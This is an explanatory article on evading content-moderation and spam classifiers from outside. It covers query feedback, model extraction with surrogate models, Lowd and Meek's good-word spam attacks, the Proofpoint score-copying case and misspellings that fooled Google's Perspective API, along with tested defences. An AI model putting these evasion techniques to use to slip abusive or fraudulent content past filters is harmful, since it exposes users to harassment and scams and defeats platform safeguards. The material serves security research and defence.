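# Black-box evasion of content-moderation classifiers through query feedback and model extraction

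## How automated moderation works and what outsiders can learn from it

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and emails an online service will carry. Large services leave most of these decisions to moderation classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a piece of content breaks a rule. Black-box evasion is the attempt to get rule-breaking content past such a classifier without seeing the model, its code or its training data. The person attempting it can only submit inputs and observe the results. Each input counts as one query, whether it is sent through a programming interface (an API) or published as an ordinary post. Researchers were studying the problem in email spam filters in 2005 and, by 2026, in large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots.

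Automated systems now make nearly all removals on at least one very large platform. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos, about 0.5% of uploads, and automated systems handled 178.0 million of them (97%), according to IT-Online. The automated share was 87% in the previous quarter, based on the totals in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok also restored 8.8 million videos after further review in the first quarter of 2026, so mistaken removals run into the millions. The removal and restoration counts don't include rule-breaking videos that TikTok missed.

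### The route of one comment

TikTok runs automated checks on a post before it appears. The company describes the stages in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general.

The simplest check compares the comment with lists of known material. For text, these are keyword lists, which also help to catch variations on the listed words. For images, they are lists of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files already identified as forbidden. Child-protection organisations compile such lists for abuse imagery. A keyword list is fast and predictable, but it cannot distinguish the rice comment from "I felt like an idiot when my rice burned". That requires a classifier, whose output also depends on the surrounding words. It might return a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

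Services turn a model's score into a decision in a separate step. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that on Facebook and Instagram, a model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. The outcome depends on a threshold, the score at or above which the service blocks content or sends it for review, and a service may have several. If this service removes comments automatically from 0.95 and sends them for human review from 0.80, the rice comment goes to a reviewer. The company can change either threshold without changing the model, so an outsider who has worked out how the model scores comments may still not know what the service will do with them. TikTok reserves automatic removal for high-confidence cases, and gives nudity and youth safety as examples.

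Meta's *How review teams work* uses bullying as its example of a post that the technology may be unsure about, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Reviewers are scarce, so Meta ranks the posts awaiting review by severity, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. A mild insult that few people share could wait a long time. Posts that pass may also be reviewed again later. TikTok may send a video back to moderators once it has gathered many views, and any user can report a post. Both companies also feed reviewers' decisions back into their models, so what someone learns about a filter may be wrong within a few months.

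If the reviewer finds a violation, TikTok removes the comment, tells the commenter why and adds a strike to the account. It counts strikes by policy area or by feature, such as comments, and gives some rules more weight than others. Strikes expire after 90 days, but too many in one area can lead to a permanent ban. The commenter can appeal, and a human moderator decides the appeal.

The service can also leave a comment up but show it to fewer people. Business Cafe reported that comment removals on TikTok fell significantly in the last quarter of 2025 because the company had come to prefer demoting possibly offensive comments to deleting them. A demoted comment can look to its author exactly like one that passed the filter, so someone testing the filter may mistake a demotion for a success.

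### Language models as moderators in 2026

In its California filing, TikTok says it is only starting to use LLMs for moderation, including to extract factual claims from videos so that moderators can assess them faster. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta was testing enforcement tools built on LLMs and would cut back on outside contractors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. The company planned to deploy them "over the next few years" wherever they had consistently beaten its existing methods, with people keeping the final say on appeals against disabled accounts.

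The change seems to have come faster than that. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. For some types of content, the company wants them to handle 90% of moderation tasks by the end of 2026. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for the work before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The training material included reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to the report.

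LLMs have not replaced older moderation systems. Meta employees told The Guardian in November that the company uses a mixture of LLMs and older filtering and classifying algorithms, according to Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). One of them said that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how a post ranks, which makes the reasons for some decisions very hard to find even from inside. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends its moderation LLM for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle poorly, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier on, and for cases where speed matters less than a good explanation. Most comments on a busy platform fit none of these descriptions, which is a practical reason to keep both kinds of model.

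Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's moderation LLMs miss nuance, especially outside English, and often take down posts that should stay, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta responded that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Those figures come from internal tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no account of what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. The figures deserve little weight until Meta publishes its method. Even then, an average over ordinary posts would reveal little about posts that someone has repeatedly rewritten until they pass.

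### What an outsider may hold

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two versions of a model that anyone can download and use to label text under their own written policy. People who run the model on their own machine can privately test as many comments as their hardware allows and trace how each word affects the output. Although this is not black-box access, it is relevant to black-box attacks because someone can practise on their own model before trying a platform's.

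OpenAI runs a free moderation API, subject to a rate limit. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns an overall flag and, for each category of harm, a flag and a score. Websites use the results to filter content, route it to reviewers or act against accounts that submit flagged material, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. They can also be stricter than OpenAI. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a tool that rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold the customer chooses. A person with access to the same API can therefore learn a comment's exact score but still has to guess the threshold a particular website uses.

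Most people have only an account. They post, and they see what happens.

### Scores, labels and survival

These kinds of access lead to different feedback. With score feedback, the classifier returns a number. With label-only feedback, it returns a verdict, such as block or allow. With survival feedback, the only signal is whether a post stays up or keeps its reach. The next example returns to the rice comment, with invented scores and a simpler site that blocks everything scoring 0.80 or higher and has no human reviewers.

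| Version of the comment | Score feedback | Label-only feedback | Survival feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot cooks rice like that" | 0.91 | block | disappears |
| "Only a fool cooks rice like that" | 0.84 | block | disappears |
| "Nobody sensible cooks rice like that" | 0.62 | allow | stays up, no replies |

An author who sees scores learns from the second attempt that changing one noun lowered the score by 0.07 and that a slightly larger drop will be enough, whereas one who sees only labels learns just that the attempt failed. A binary label carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 1 with two decimals can take 101 values and so carries up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The greater advantage of a score is that it shows whether each small change moves the comment towards the threshold, while a label changes only when the comment crosses it.

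A comment that stays up is even harder to interpret. The third version drew no replies, which could mean that the site demoted it or that nobody cared. Suppose a normal comment gets a reply 30% of the time and a demoted one 5% of the time, and that the author starts out thinking demotion as likely as not. One silent comment raises the probability of demotion from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%. The author can become surer only by posting more, and three silent comments in a row, if they are independent, raise the probability to 71%.

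Real platforms combine these signals. When TikTok removes a comment and names the rule it broke, the author gets both a label and a reason for it. The other notices in TikTok's filing cover bans and content kept out of its main recommendation feed, and users see the second kind only if they have already turned on analytics. Someone whose comment is only moved down the thread may get no notice.

### When a changed comment counts as evasion

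A perturbation is a change to content that aims to alter the classifier's output but not what people understand. Suppose a comment x breaks a rule and has a score s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. A changed version x′ evades the classifier if s(x′) < t and people who read it still take it to mean what x meant. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Replacing the rice comment with "Nice kitchen" gets it past the filter but removes the insult. "Nobody sensible cooks rice like that" is harder to judge. The author has evaded the filter if readers find it as insulting as the original. But if they find it milder, and the rule permits mild rudeness, the comment complies with the rule and the classifier was right to pass it. Only human readers can settle which is the case, so any success rate measured without them is doubtful.

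The meaning of a post also depends on who reads it. "Only a genius cooks rice like that" is an insult to readers who catch the sarcasm and a compliment to everyone else. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to Meta's plans of March 2026, they warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, gives a real example of coded language in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, its submission to the Board. Some users write a juice-box emoji for "Jews" because the words sound alike, and a reviewer who has never seen the code may miss what the intended audience understands.

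It is much easier to alter a picture without changing its meaning than to do the same with text. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can shift every one of them by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Words can't be adjusted so finely. A writer either keeps "idiot" or replaces it, and the replacement can change what the sentence claims. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline. A screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top looks visibly different but is just as false, while another copy looks almost identical but has been made true by two small word changes. A filter that matches anything similar will remove the true copy, and one that requires a close match will miss the screenshot. Misspellings do help an attacker who is altering text, because people read straight through many of them.

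### Copies, and how to count success

An outsider who can send a classifier enough queries can try to copy it, a process called model extraction. The attacker collects inputs, records the classifier's output for each, and trains a new model to give the same outputs. The copy's internal structure can differ from the original's.

A surrogate model is any model that the attacker controls and uses in place of the target. It may be an extracted copy of the target or an independently trained model, such as a downloaded one. Attempts on a surrogate can fail without penalty and without anyone else seeing them.

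Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the target. If the two agree on 920 of 1,000 comments, fidelity is 92%. This differs from accuracy because a faithful copy also reproduces the target's mistakes, which are what an attacker values. High fidelity can be misleading, however. If the target allows 95% of comments, a surrogate that allows everything has 95% fidelity despite being useless.

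An adversarial example transfers when it is made to fool one model and also fools another. If an attacker prepares 100 comments that fool the surrogate and 40 of them also fool the platform, the transfer rate is 40%. A surrogate with high fidelity on everyday comments may still produce examples that transfer poorly, because adversarial examples differ from everyday comments.

The basic measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempted inputs that evade the classifier under the study's conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. A 90% rate against a classifier that returns scores and allows unlimited attempts is little evidence that the attack would work on a platform that returns no scores and allows only one attempt. Studies therefore also need to count total queries, which show how much probing the attack took, and flagged queries, which the classifier judged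 to be violating and which may each bring a penalty. An attack that needs 50 queries per comment, 45 of them flagged, would be easy to carry out on an anonymous API but would probably lead to a ban on an account that collects strikes.

### Who does the probing

Ordinary users may use the same methods as abusers. Someone whose harmless post was removed may change a word, post again and see whether it stays up, which sends the platform the same sequence of queries a harasser would. Many people have harmless posts removed. TikTok puts the accuracy of its automated decisions in the EU at 97.6%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and the remaining 2.4% is a great many posts when removals exceed 100 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram was removed by mistake, but people post hundreds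 of billions of items in a quarter. On 200 billion items, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 million wrongful removals. Because Meta's rate is a share of all content, it also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which someone whose post was removed would want to know.

Appeals are the official remedy, but they do not always get a reply, which helps explain why people experiment with moderation systems. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. According to Infobae, the group could document a reply in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal. Because the group collects complaints rather than sampling posts at random, these figures do not show how Meta treats appeals in general.

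Auditors need the same access to measure whether a filter treats dialects, languages or political camps alike. Aswad and colleagues urge Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results. If a company does not publish its results, auditors have to send queries and record the answers themselves, which may require the company's consent. TikTok's American terms of service, in force since January 2026, forbid users to reverse engineer its algorithms or extract data with automated tools without its written approval.

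## Email spam filters: probing a simple filter and copying a commercial one

A spammer can test an email filter without anyone's permission by opening an account with a public mail service, sending messages to it and seeing which ones land in the junk folder. This is label-only feedback, and a blocked test message wastes little more than the effort of sending it. In 2005 Daniel Lowd, then at the University of Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research worked out how much a spammer could learn this way.

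They concentrated on linear filters, which were common at the time. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total is too high. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that appears in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and so makes a message less likely to be blocked. Maximum entropy (maxent) filters, now better known as logistic regression, add up weights in the same way, but their training sets all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

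### What one verdict gives away

Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 5 or more and has weights for only four words: "free" (+3), "pills" (+4), "meeting" (−2) and "regards" (−1). The sender sees the verdicts but not the scores.

| Message | Hidden score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| free pills | 7 | block |
| free pills regards | 6 | block |
| free pills meeting | 5 | block |
| free pills meeting regards | 4 | allow |

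Adding "regards" lowers the score of both the first and third messages by a point, but the sender can tell only with the third, where the verdict changes. The last two messages differ only in the word "regards", so its weight must be negative. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call such a pair a sign witness. The blocked message in the pair can also be used to test other words, because it scores exactly 5 and any new word with a negative weight will get it through.

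To find a pair, the spammer changes a message that passes into one that doesn't, one word at a time. The verdict must flip at some point, but the resulting pair may not be useful. If the spammer builds up "free pills" from an empty message, the score goes from 0 to 3 to 7 and the verdict flips at "pills". No single innocent word in this filter can bring a score of 7 back below 5, so the spammer can't use that pair to learn about the other words.

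The spammer doesn't need to know every weight, only to find a passing message that still sells the product. Lowd and Meek made this precise with a cost function. Let xᵃ be the message the spammer would ideally send, and let the cost of sending x instead be

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ records feature i of the message, such as whether it contains a given word, and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all messages that pass. Their question was how many queries a spammer needs to find a passing message whose cost is at most k times that minimum. They counted a method as efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

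In the toy filter, if each added or deleted word has a cost of 1, "free pills meeting regards" has a cost of 2. The lowest-cost message that passes is "pills", which scores 4 and has a cost of 1 because only "free" was deleted. A spammer who thought "free" and "pills" were each worth five extra words would set the cost of deleting either one at 5 and keep the longer message. The cost function replaces a human reader's judgment of whether the message still does its job. Lowd and Meek used a cost of 1 per word in their experiments and did not ask readers to judge the messages.

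For features that can take any value, they proved that the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The spammer estimates each weight by changing one feature's value until the verdict flips, then repeatedly halving the interval containing the flip.

The weights of words that are simply present or absent are harder to learn. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change a verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. But Lowd and Meek proved that when all changes count equally, a spammer can efficiently find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from any message that passes, undoes its changes from the original spam one by one as long as it still passes, and then looks for two changes that a single different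 change could replace. In the toy filter, this procedure would drop "meeting" and "regards" and delete "free" instead. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would lower the spam score more than the two weakest current changes combined, and the procedure would find that swap. A spammer can therefore evade a filter easily even when nobody could work out all its weights.

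### Words that disguise any message

Lowd and Meek tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. The filters had almost 290,000 features, and the simulated spammer could alter about 23,000 English dictionary words. Over 1,000 runs per filter, the median attack changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maxent. The median excess over the minimum number of changes was 14% for naive Bayes and 17% for maxent, and the largest was 50%. The median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent. Limiting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words cut this to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude runs that never found a sign witness to start from, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maxent. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve the problem.

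Few spammers would send 119,000 test emails to disguise one message, but a linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so one list of words with negative weights can disguise all of a spammer's mail. In their other 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the words' average weights to calculate how many a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

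They first considered spammers who guess which words to add without querying the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers were already doing it that, on average, a random word made a message look more like spam. The most common English words helped so little that a spammer would need between 845 and 2,110 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) described both tactics as ineffective against naive Bayes. Choosing words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam worked far better. With the best such lists, spammers needed 112 words against naive Bayes, using Reuters news articles, and 149 against maxent, using old newsgroup posts.

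Querying the filter shortened the list further. The simpler attack added dictionary words one at a time to a message that the filter barely blocked, and kept each word that got the message through. The more thorough attack also ranked these good words by testing them against words with positive weights.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maxent: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
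| Comparing public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Keeping the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Ranking words to find the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the extra queries are worth sending depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

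Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, letting through 31% less spam, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could send queries because it relied heavily on a few words. The spammer's single best word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked spam past maxent, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained maxent to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but maxent was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

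These filters simulated what a mail service might run. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that came from users' labelling errors. A real service would probably want a lower rate, but the filters were more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek tried 5%.

They also considered how a mail service might respond. It could give some wrong verdicts on purpose, but a spammer can overcome this by repeating each test. If the filter flips 10% of its verdicts at random, the majority of five repeats is wrong less than 1% of the time, while the service's users put up with 10% more errors on their own mail. Looking for lists of unrelated words would not help much either, since a spammer can work the good words into plausible paragraphs.

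Retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. They added good words to spam, up to 100 per message, until it got through. With the simpler attack's words, the amount of spam blocked fell by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maxent. They then retrained both filters on examples of the disguised spam, and the amount blocked returned to within 1.4% of its original level or slightly above it. The test favoured the defender, because the disguised messages used to test the retrained filters drew on the same word lists as those used to retrain them. Lowd and Meek also chose how heavily to weight the new examples by looking at performance on test data, and the simulated spammer did not get to probe the retrained filter. In practice, retraining starts a race between the spammer and the mail service, and Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that the mail service would be faster.

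### Curved boundaries

If each message is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, a linear filter separates blocked from allowed messages with a flat surface. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory from linear filters to the broader class of filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For example, an anomaly detector that allows only messages within a certain distance of typical mail has a convex allowed region.

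Their method is easiest to follow when the blocked region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum of all the changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. The attacker picks a cost C and, for each of the D features, creates two test messages, one with only that feature raised and one with only that feature lowered, each by enough to cost C. If the filter blocks all 2D messages, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every mixture of them, so no message within cost C can pass. If one passes, the minimum cost is at most C. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimum, and the attacker can then try a cost within that range.

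The number of rounds is L = ⌈log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε))⌉, where G is the initial ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound and ε is the margin of error the attacker accepts. With D = 1,000 features, bounds that differ by a factor of 64 and a margin of 10%, L is 6, and the attack needs at most 12,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also gave a refined version whose query count grows roughly as L + D√L instead of L·D. No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 1,000 in this example.

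A convex allowed region is harder to search, because the passing message closest to the one the attacker wants to send may require changes to many features at once. Nelson and colleagues used a random sampling method whose number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. This meets the formal definition of efficient, but for 1,000 features D⁵ is 10¹⁵, more emails than anyone could send. The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures the distance between messages. With ordinary straight-line distance and a convex blocked region, it can grow exponentially with the number of features.

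These attacks do not require reconstructing the filter's decision boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for convex regions. However, the attacker must know which features the filter uses and be able to submit any combination of their values, and the filter must answer consistently and stay the same throughout the attack. The guarantees also assume that features vary continuously, so they do not carry over directly to filters that check whether an email contains particular words, such as "meeting". Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignored secrecy, and noted that queries centred on the message the attacker wants to send make the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

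### The scores in Proofpoint's headers

All these counts are for an attacker who sees only verdicts. Seeing scores makes the work much easier. Suppose the toy filter returns scores of 7 for "free pills", 1 for "free meeting" and 2 for "pills meeting". These scores give three equations in three unknowns, and the only solution is +3 for "free", +4 for "pills" and −2 for "meeting". None of the messages had to be near the threshold, and only one would have been blocked. An outsider with enough scored email could estimate the weights without designing any tests.

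In 2019, outsiders could collect such scores from a commercial filter sold by Proofpoint, a company that protects organisations' email. The filter wrote its spam scores into each message's header, the technical section that most readers never see. That September, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, researchers at Silent Break Security, presented an attack on it at the security conference DerbyCon. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe their code as stealing sets of scored emails and building a copycat model from them.

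PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, describes the steps. The email headers held several scores, and the researchers used simple correlations to choose the one that best reflected the overall judgement of an email. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each email, ignoring their order. They ran this surrogate on their own machine, so they could look for influential words without sending anything to Proofpoint. Some ordinary business terms scored well, and words related to software and unsubscribing scored badly. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real product.

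This was a good-word attack in which the researchers searched for the words using a copy of the filter. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which introduced an earlier version of MITRE's catalogue, also reported from the company's own experience that attackers steal models in order to evade them. The Proofpoint case provides much less measurement than Lowd and Meek's simulations. According to the case record, the emails got past the live system, which shows that the attack was possible. But the record doesn't include how many emails the researchers tried, how many got through, or how closely the surrogate matched the original, so it's unclear how well the attack worked.

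In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed how much a better score would help an attacker. It said the copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam and that played no part in detecting viruses or malware. It also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that could not be copied from a batch of collected emails because it adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time.

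These are reasonable objections, but Proofpoint gave no test results to support them. Frequent updates protect a filter only if they change the weights that the attacker has learned. A new rule against one spam campaign may not change the weight of an ordinary business word. The point about the intermediate score is stronger, since raising that score would not necessarily change the final verdict. But that point is hard to reconcile with the case record's statement that the emails went undetected, and neither account gives enough detail to resolve the conflict.

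Proofpoint acknowledged that the issue affected every version of the product. Its advisory announced no change to the model but told customers how to keep the scores from reaching senders. If a customer's mail server accepted a message for an address that didn't exist and then bounced it, the bounce could carry the scores back to the sender. Proofpoint therefore recommended that customers reject mail for unknown recipients instead of accepting it first. It presented leaving the scores out of headers as optional, although it said that doing so would not make the product any less effective. Hiding scores has become a standard suggestion for defending classifiers.

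### A severity of 3.7

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives it a severity of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) shows that NIST, the US government's standards institute, first rated the attack on 2 April 2020 as easy to carry out, with a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity. Under the scoring formula, that comes to 9.1, or critical. On 5 May, after someone had added Proofpoint's response to the entry, NIST changed the difficulty to high, the impact on confidentiality to low and the impact on integrity to none, which lowered the score to 3.7.

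The formula combines the difficulty of an attack with the harm it does to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. The rating includes a limited leak of information under confidentiality, but it does not account for what happens when a fraudulent email reaches an employee who trusts the filter. Treating a wrongly delivered email as even a low loss of integrity would raise the score from 3.7 to 4.8, which counts as medium. The rating also leaves out the accuracy of the copy, the share of emails that got through and the number of organisations exposed.

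A scheme designed for programming errors fits this case badly. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) classifies the flaw as an "incorrect comparison", but the published attack did not depend on any incorrect comparison. The product calculated its scores as intended and gave them to people who could learn from them. Both the 3.7 rating and the original 9.1 are therefore weak evidence of how serious a problem copying a filter is.

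### When words interact

Filters have since moved away from adding up scores for individual words. Proofpoint now uses transformers, the neural-network design behind LLMs, because they capture how the words in an email relate to one another. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also filters email, describes training a model on the sentiment and intent of sales messages, including how they establish credibility and call for action.

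Such models undermine the assumption that made good-word lists so efficient, which is that a given word always moves the score in the same direction. Suppose the toy filter also adds 3 points whenever "pills" and "meeting" occur together. "Meeting" still lowers the score of "free" from 3 to 1, but it now raises "free pills" from 7 to 8. A list that works for one message may therefore raise the score of another. The copy of Proofpoint's filter doesn't show how far this protects a modern filter. The copy was a neural network, but its only input was which words an email contained, and it learned from the scores of a product whose design Proofpoint did not publish. Researchers later tested directly whether outsiders can copy neural models that process words in context.

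The query counts don't carry over to neural classifiers either, because the region a neural classifier allows need not be convex and may consist of many separate parts. In an extreme example from Lowd and Meek, a filter allows exactly two messages, and a spammer who knows one of them can need exponentially many guesses to find the other. But that example concerns the worst case for finding the evasion the spammer would most prefer. A spammer will settle for any message that gets through and still sells the product, and no theorem about linear or convex filters shows that such a message is hard to find when the filter is a neural classifier.

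## Google's Perspective API: toxicity scores open to anyone

Jigsaw is a Google unit that builds tools against online harassment and censorship. From 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington, anyone could type a phrase into a public Jigsaw web page and see how toxic a new classifier called Perspective rated it. These scores were easier to see than Proofpoint's, which reached outsiders in email headers that few people read.

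### What a score meant

Websites could use the same classifier through an API, sending it a comment and receiving a score from 0 to 1, which the public page showed as a percentage. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw later added separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, and extended the free service to 18 languages. By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day.

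Crowdworkers labeled the training data. Three to ten people rated each comment, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a software project's copy of Jigsaw's documentation. If six out of ten called it toxic, its label was 0.6. According to the documentation, a score of 90% therefore means that nine in ten people would find the comment toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section. Suppose 90% of the comments scoring 90% on such a set are toxic. On a site where only 5% of all comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic fall from 9 to 9 × 5/95, or 0.47, so only about 32% of them would be toxic. A site that removed comments automatically would need a very high threshold to avoid many mistakes, and a high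 threshold makes evasion easier because the attacker doesn't have to lower the score as much.

Each website decided how to use the scores. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes sites that warned people before they posted, sorted comments for moderators or published low-scoring comments without review. A site that showed commenters their scores as they typed, to let them reconsider, also gave feedback to anyone trying to get an insult published. Jigsaw's public page gave the same feedback to people targeting sites that hid their scores.

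### Nine phrases altered by hand

The day after the page opened, four University of Washington researchers used it to attack the classifier. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine of the page's sample phrases and altered the offensive words by repeating a letter, swapping two letters, inserting a dot or spacing out the letters. Doubling one letter of "idiot" lowered the toxicity score of a phrase about climate change from 84% to 20%. A dot inside "stupid" lowered another phrase's score from 86% to 2%. All nine scores fell to 20% or below, and their average fell from 85% to 14%.

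Random changes to the insults worked less well, as Perspective had some resistance to them. It gave most random or misspelled words a toxicity score of 34%. An attacker therefore had to try several changes and check the score after each one. A change that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so the attacker could build a dictionary of altered insults and reuse it. Lowd and Meek's lists of good words saved spammers work in the same way. Hosseini and colleagues gave no figures for how often the reuse succeeded.

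Their demonstration showed that evasions existed and that people could find them by hand within a day, but it was very small. Jigsaw had chosen the phrases, most of which were one short sentence with a blunt insult. The paper doesn't count the attempts or the failures, so it gives neither an attack success rate nor a number of queries. The researchers didn't ask readers whether the altered phrases kept their force, although most are easy to read, and they didn't post anything to a website with its own threshold and moderators.

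Perspective also gave high scores to harmless phrases. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. Adding "not" lowered the nine scores by only 6 to 15 percentage points, while altering the spelling had lowered them by 62 to 84. A site would have needed a threshold above 84% to publish all nine negated phrases, and that threshold would also have let through four of the nine original insults unaltered.

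### The proposed defences

Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences but tested none. One was to add altered insults to the training data and label them as toxic, but they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. Even "idiot" has 13 variants made by doubling one letter, swapping two neighbouring letters or adding one dot, and combining two of these changes produces more.

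In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested this defence on seven hate-speech classifiers from published research. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful comments a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Automatically generated typos cut one neural classifier's F1 from 0.76 to 0.27, and training on similar typos brought it back to 0.67. The test favoured the defender, because the same program generated the typos for training and testing. When the researchers deleted the spaces between words, the F1 scores of classifiers that read whole words fell to almost zero, and training on altered text hardly helped, because each comment became one long unknown word that was unlikely to recur.

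A site could instead correct spelling before scoring a comment. Hosseini and colleagues expected this to catch many altered words but warned that it might cause more false alarms, for instance if the spell checker changed an unfamiliar surname into an insult. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, spell checking restored the same neural classifier to 0.68. A classifier of the same design, trained on different data, recovered only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with its original 0.69.

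The third proposal was to temporarily block users after several failed attempts. Hosseini and colleagues named no drawback, but their findings suggest two ways around it. An attacker could do all the guessing on Jigsaw's public page and post only a version that scored low for toxicity. An attacker with a dictionary of reusable alterations would rarely need to guess. The site might also block people for harmless comments containing phrases such as "not an idiot".

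### Jigsaw's advice and its customers

Jigsaw accepted the criticism. CJ Adams, who managed the project, praised the study in a statement that Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) printed in full. Adams called Perspective a very early-stage technology that would detect only patterns similar to toxic comments it had already seen, and invited users to submit corrections for the model to learn from. Hosseini and colleagues had warned, without testing it, that attackers could submit false corrections.

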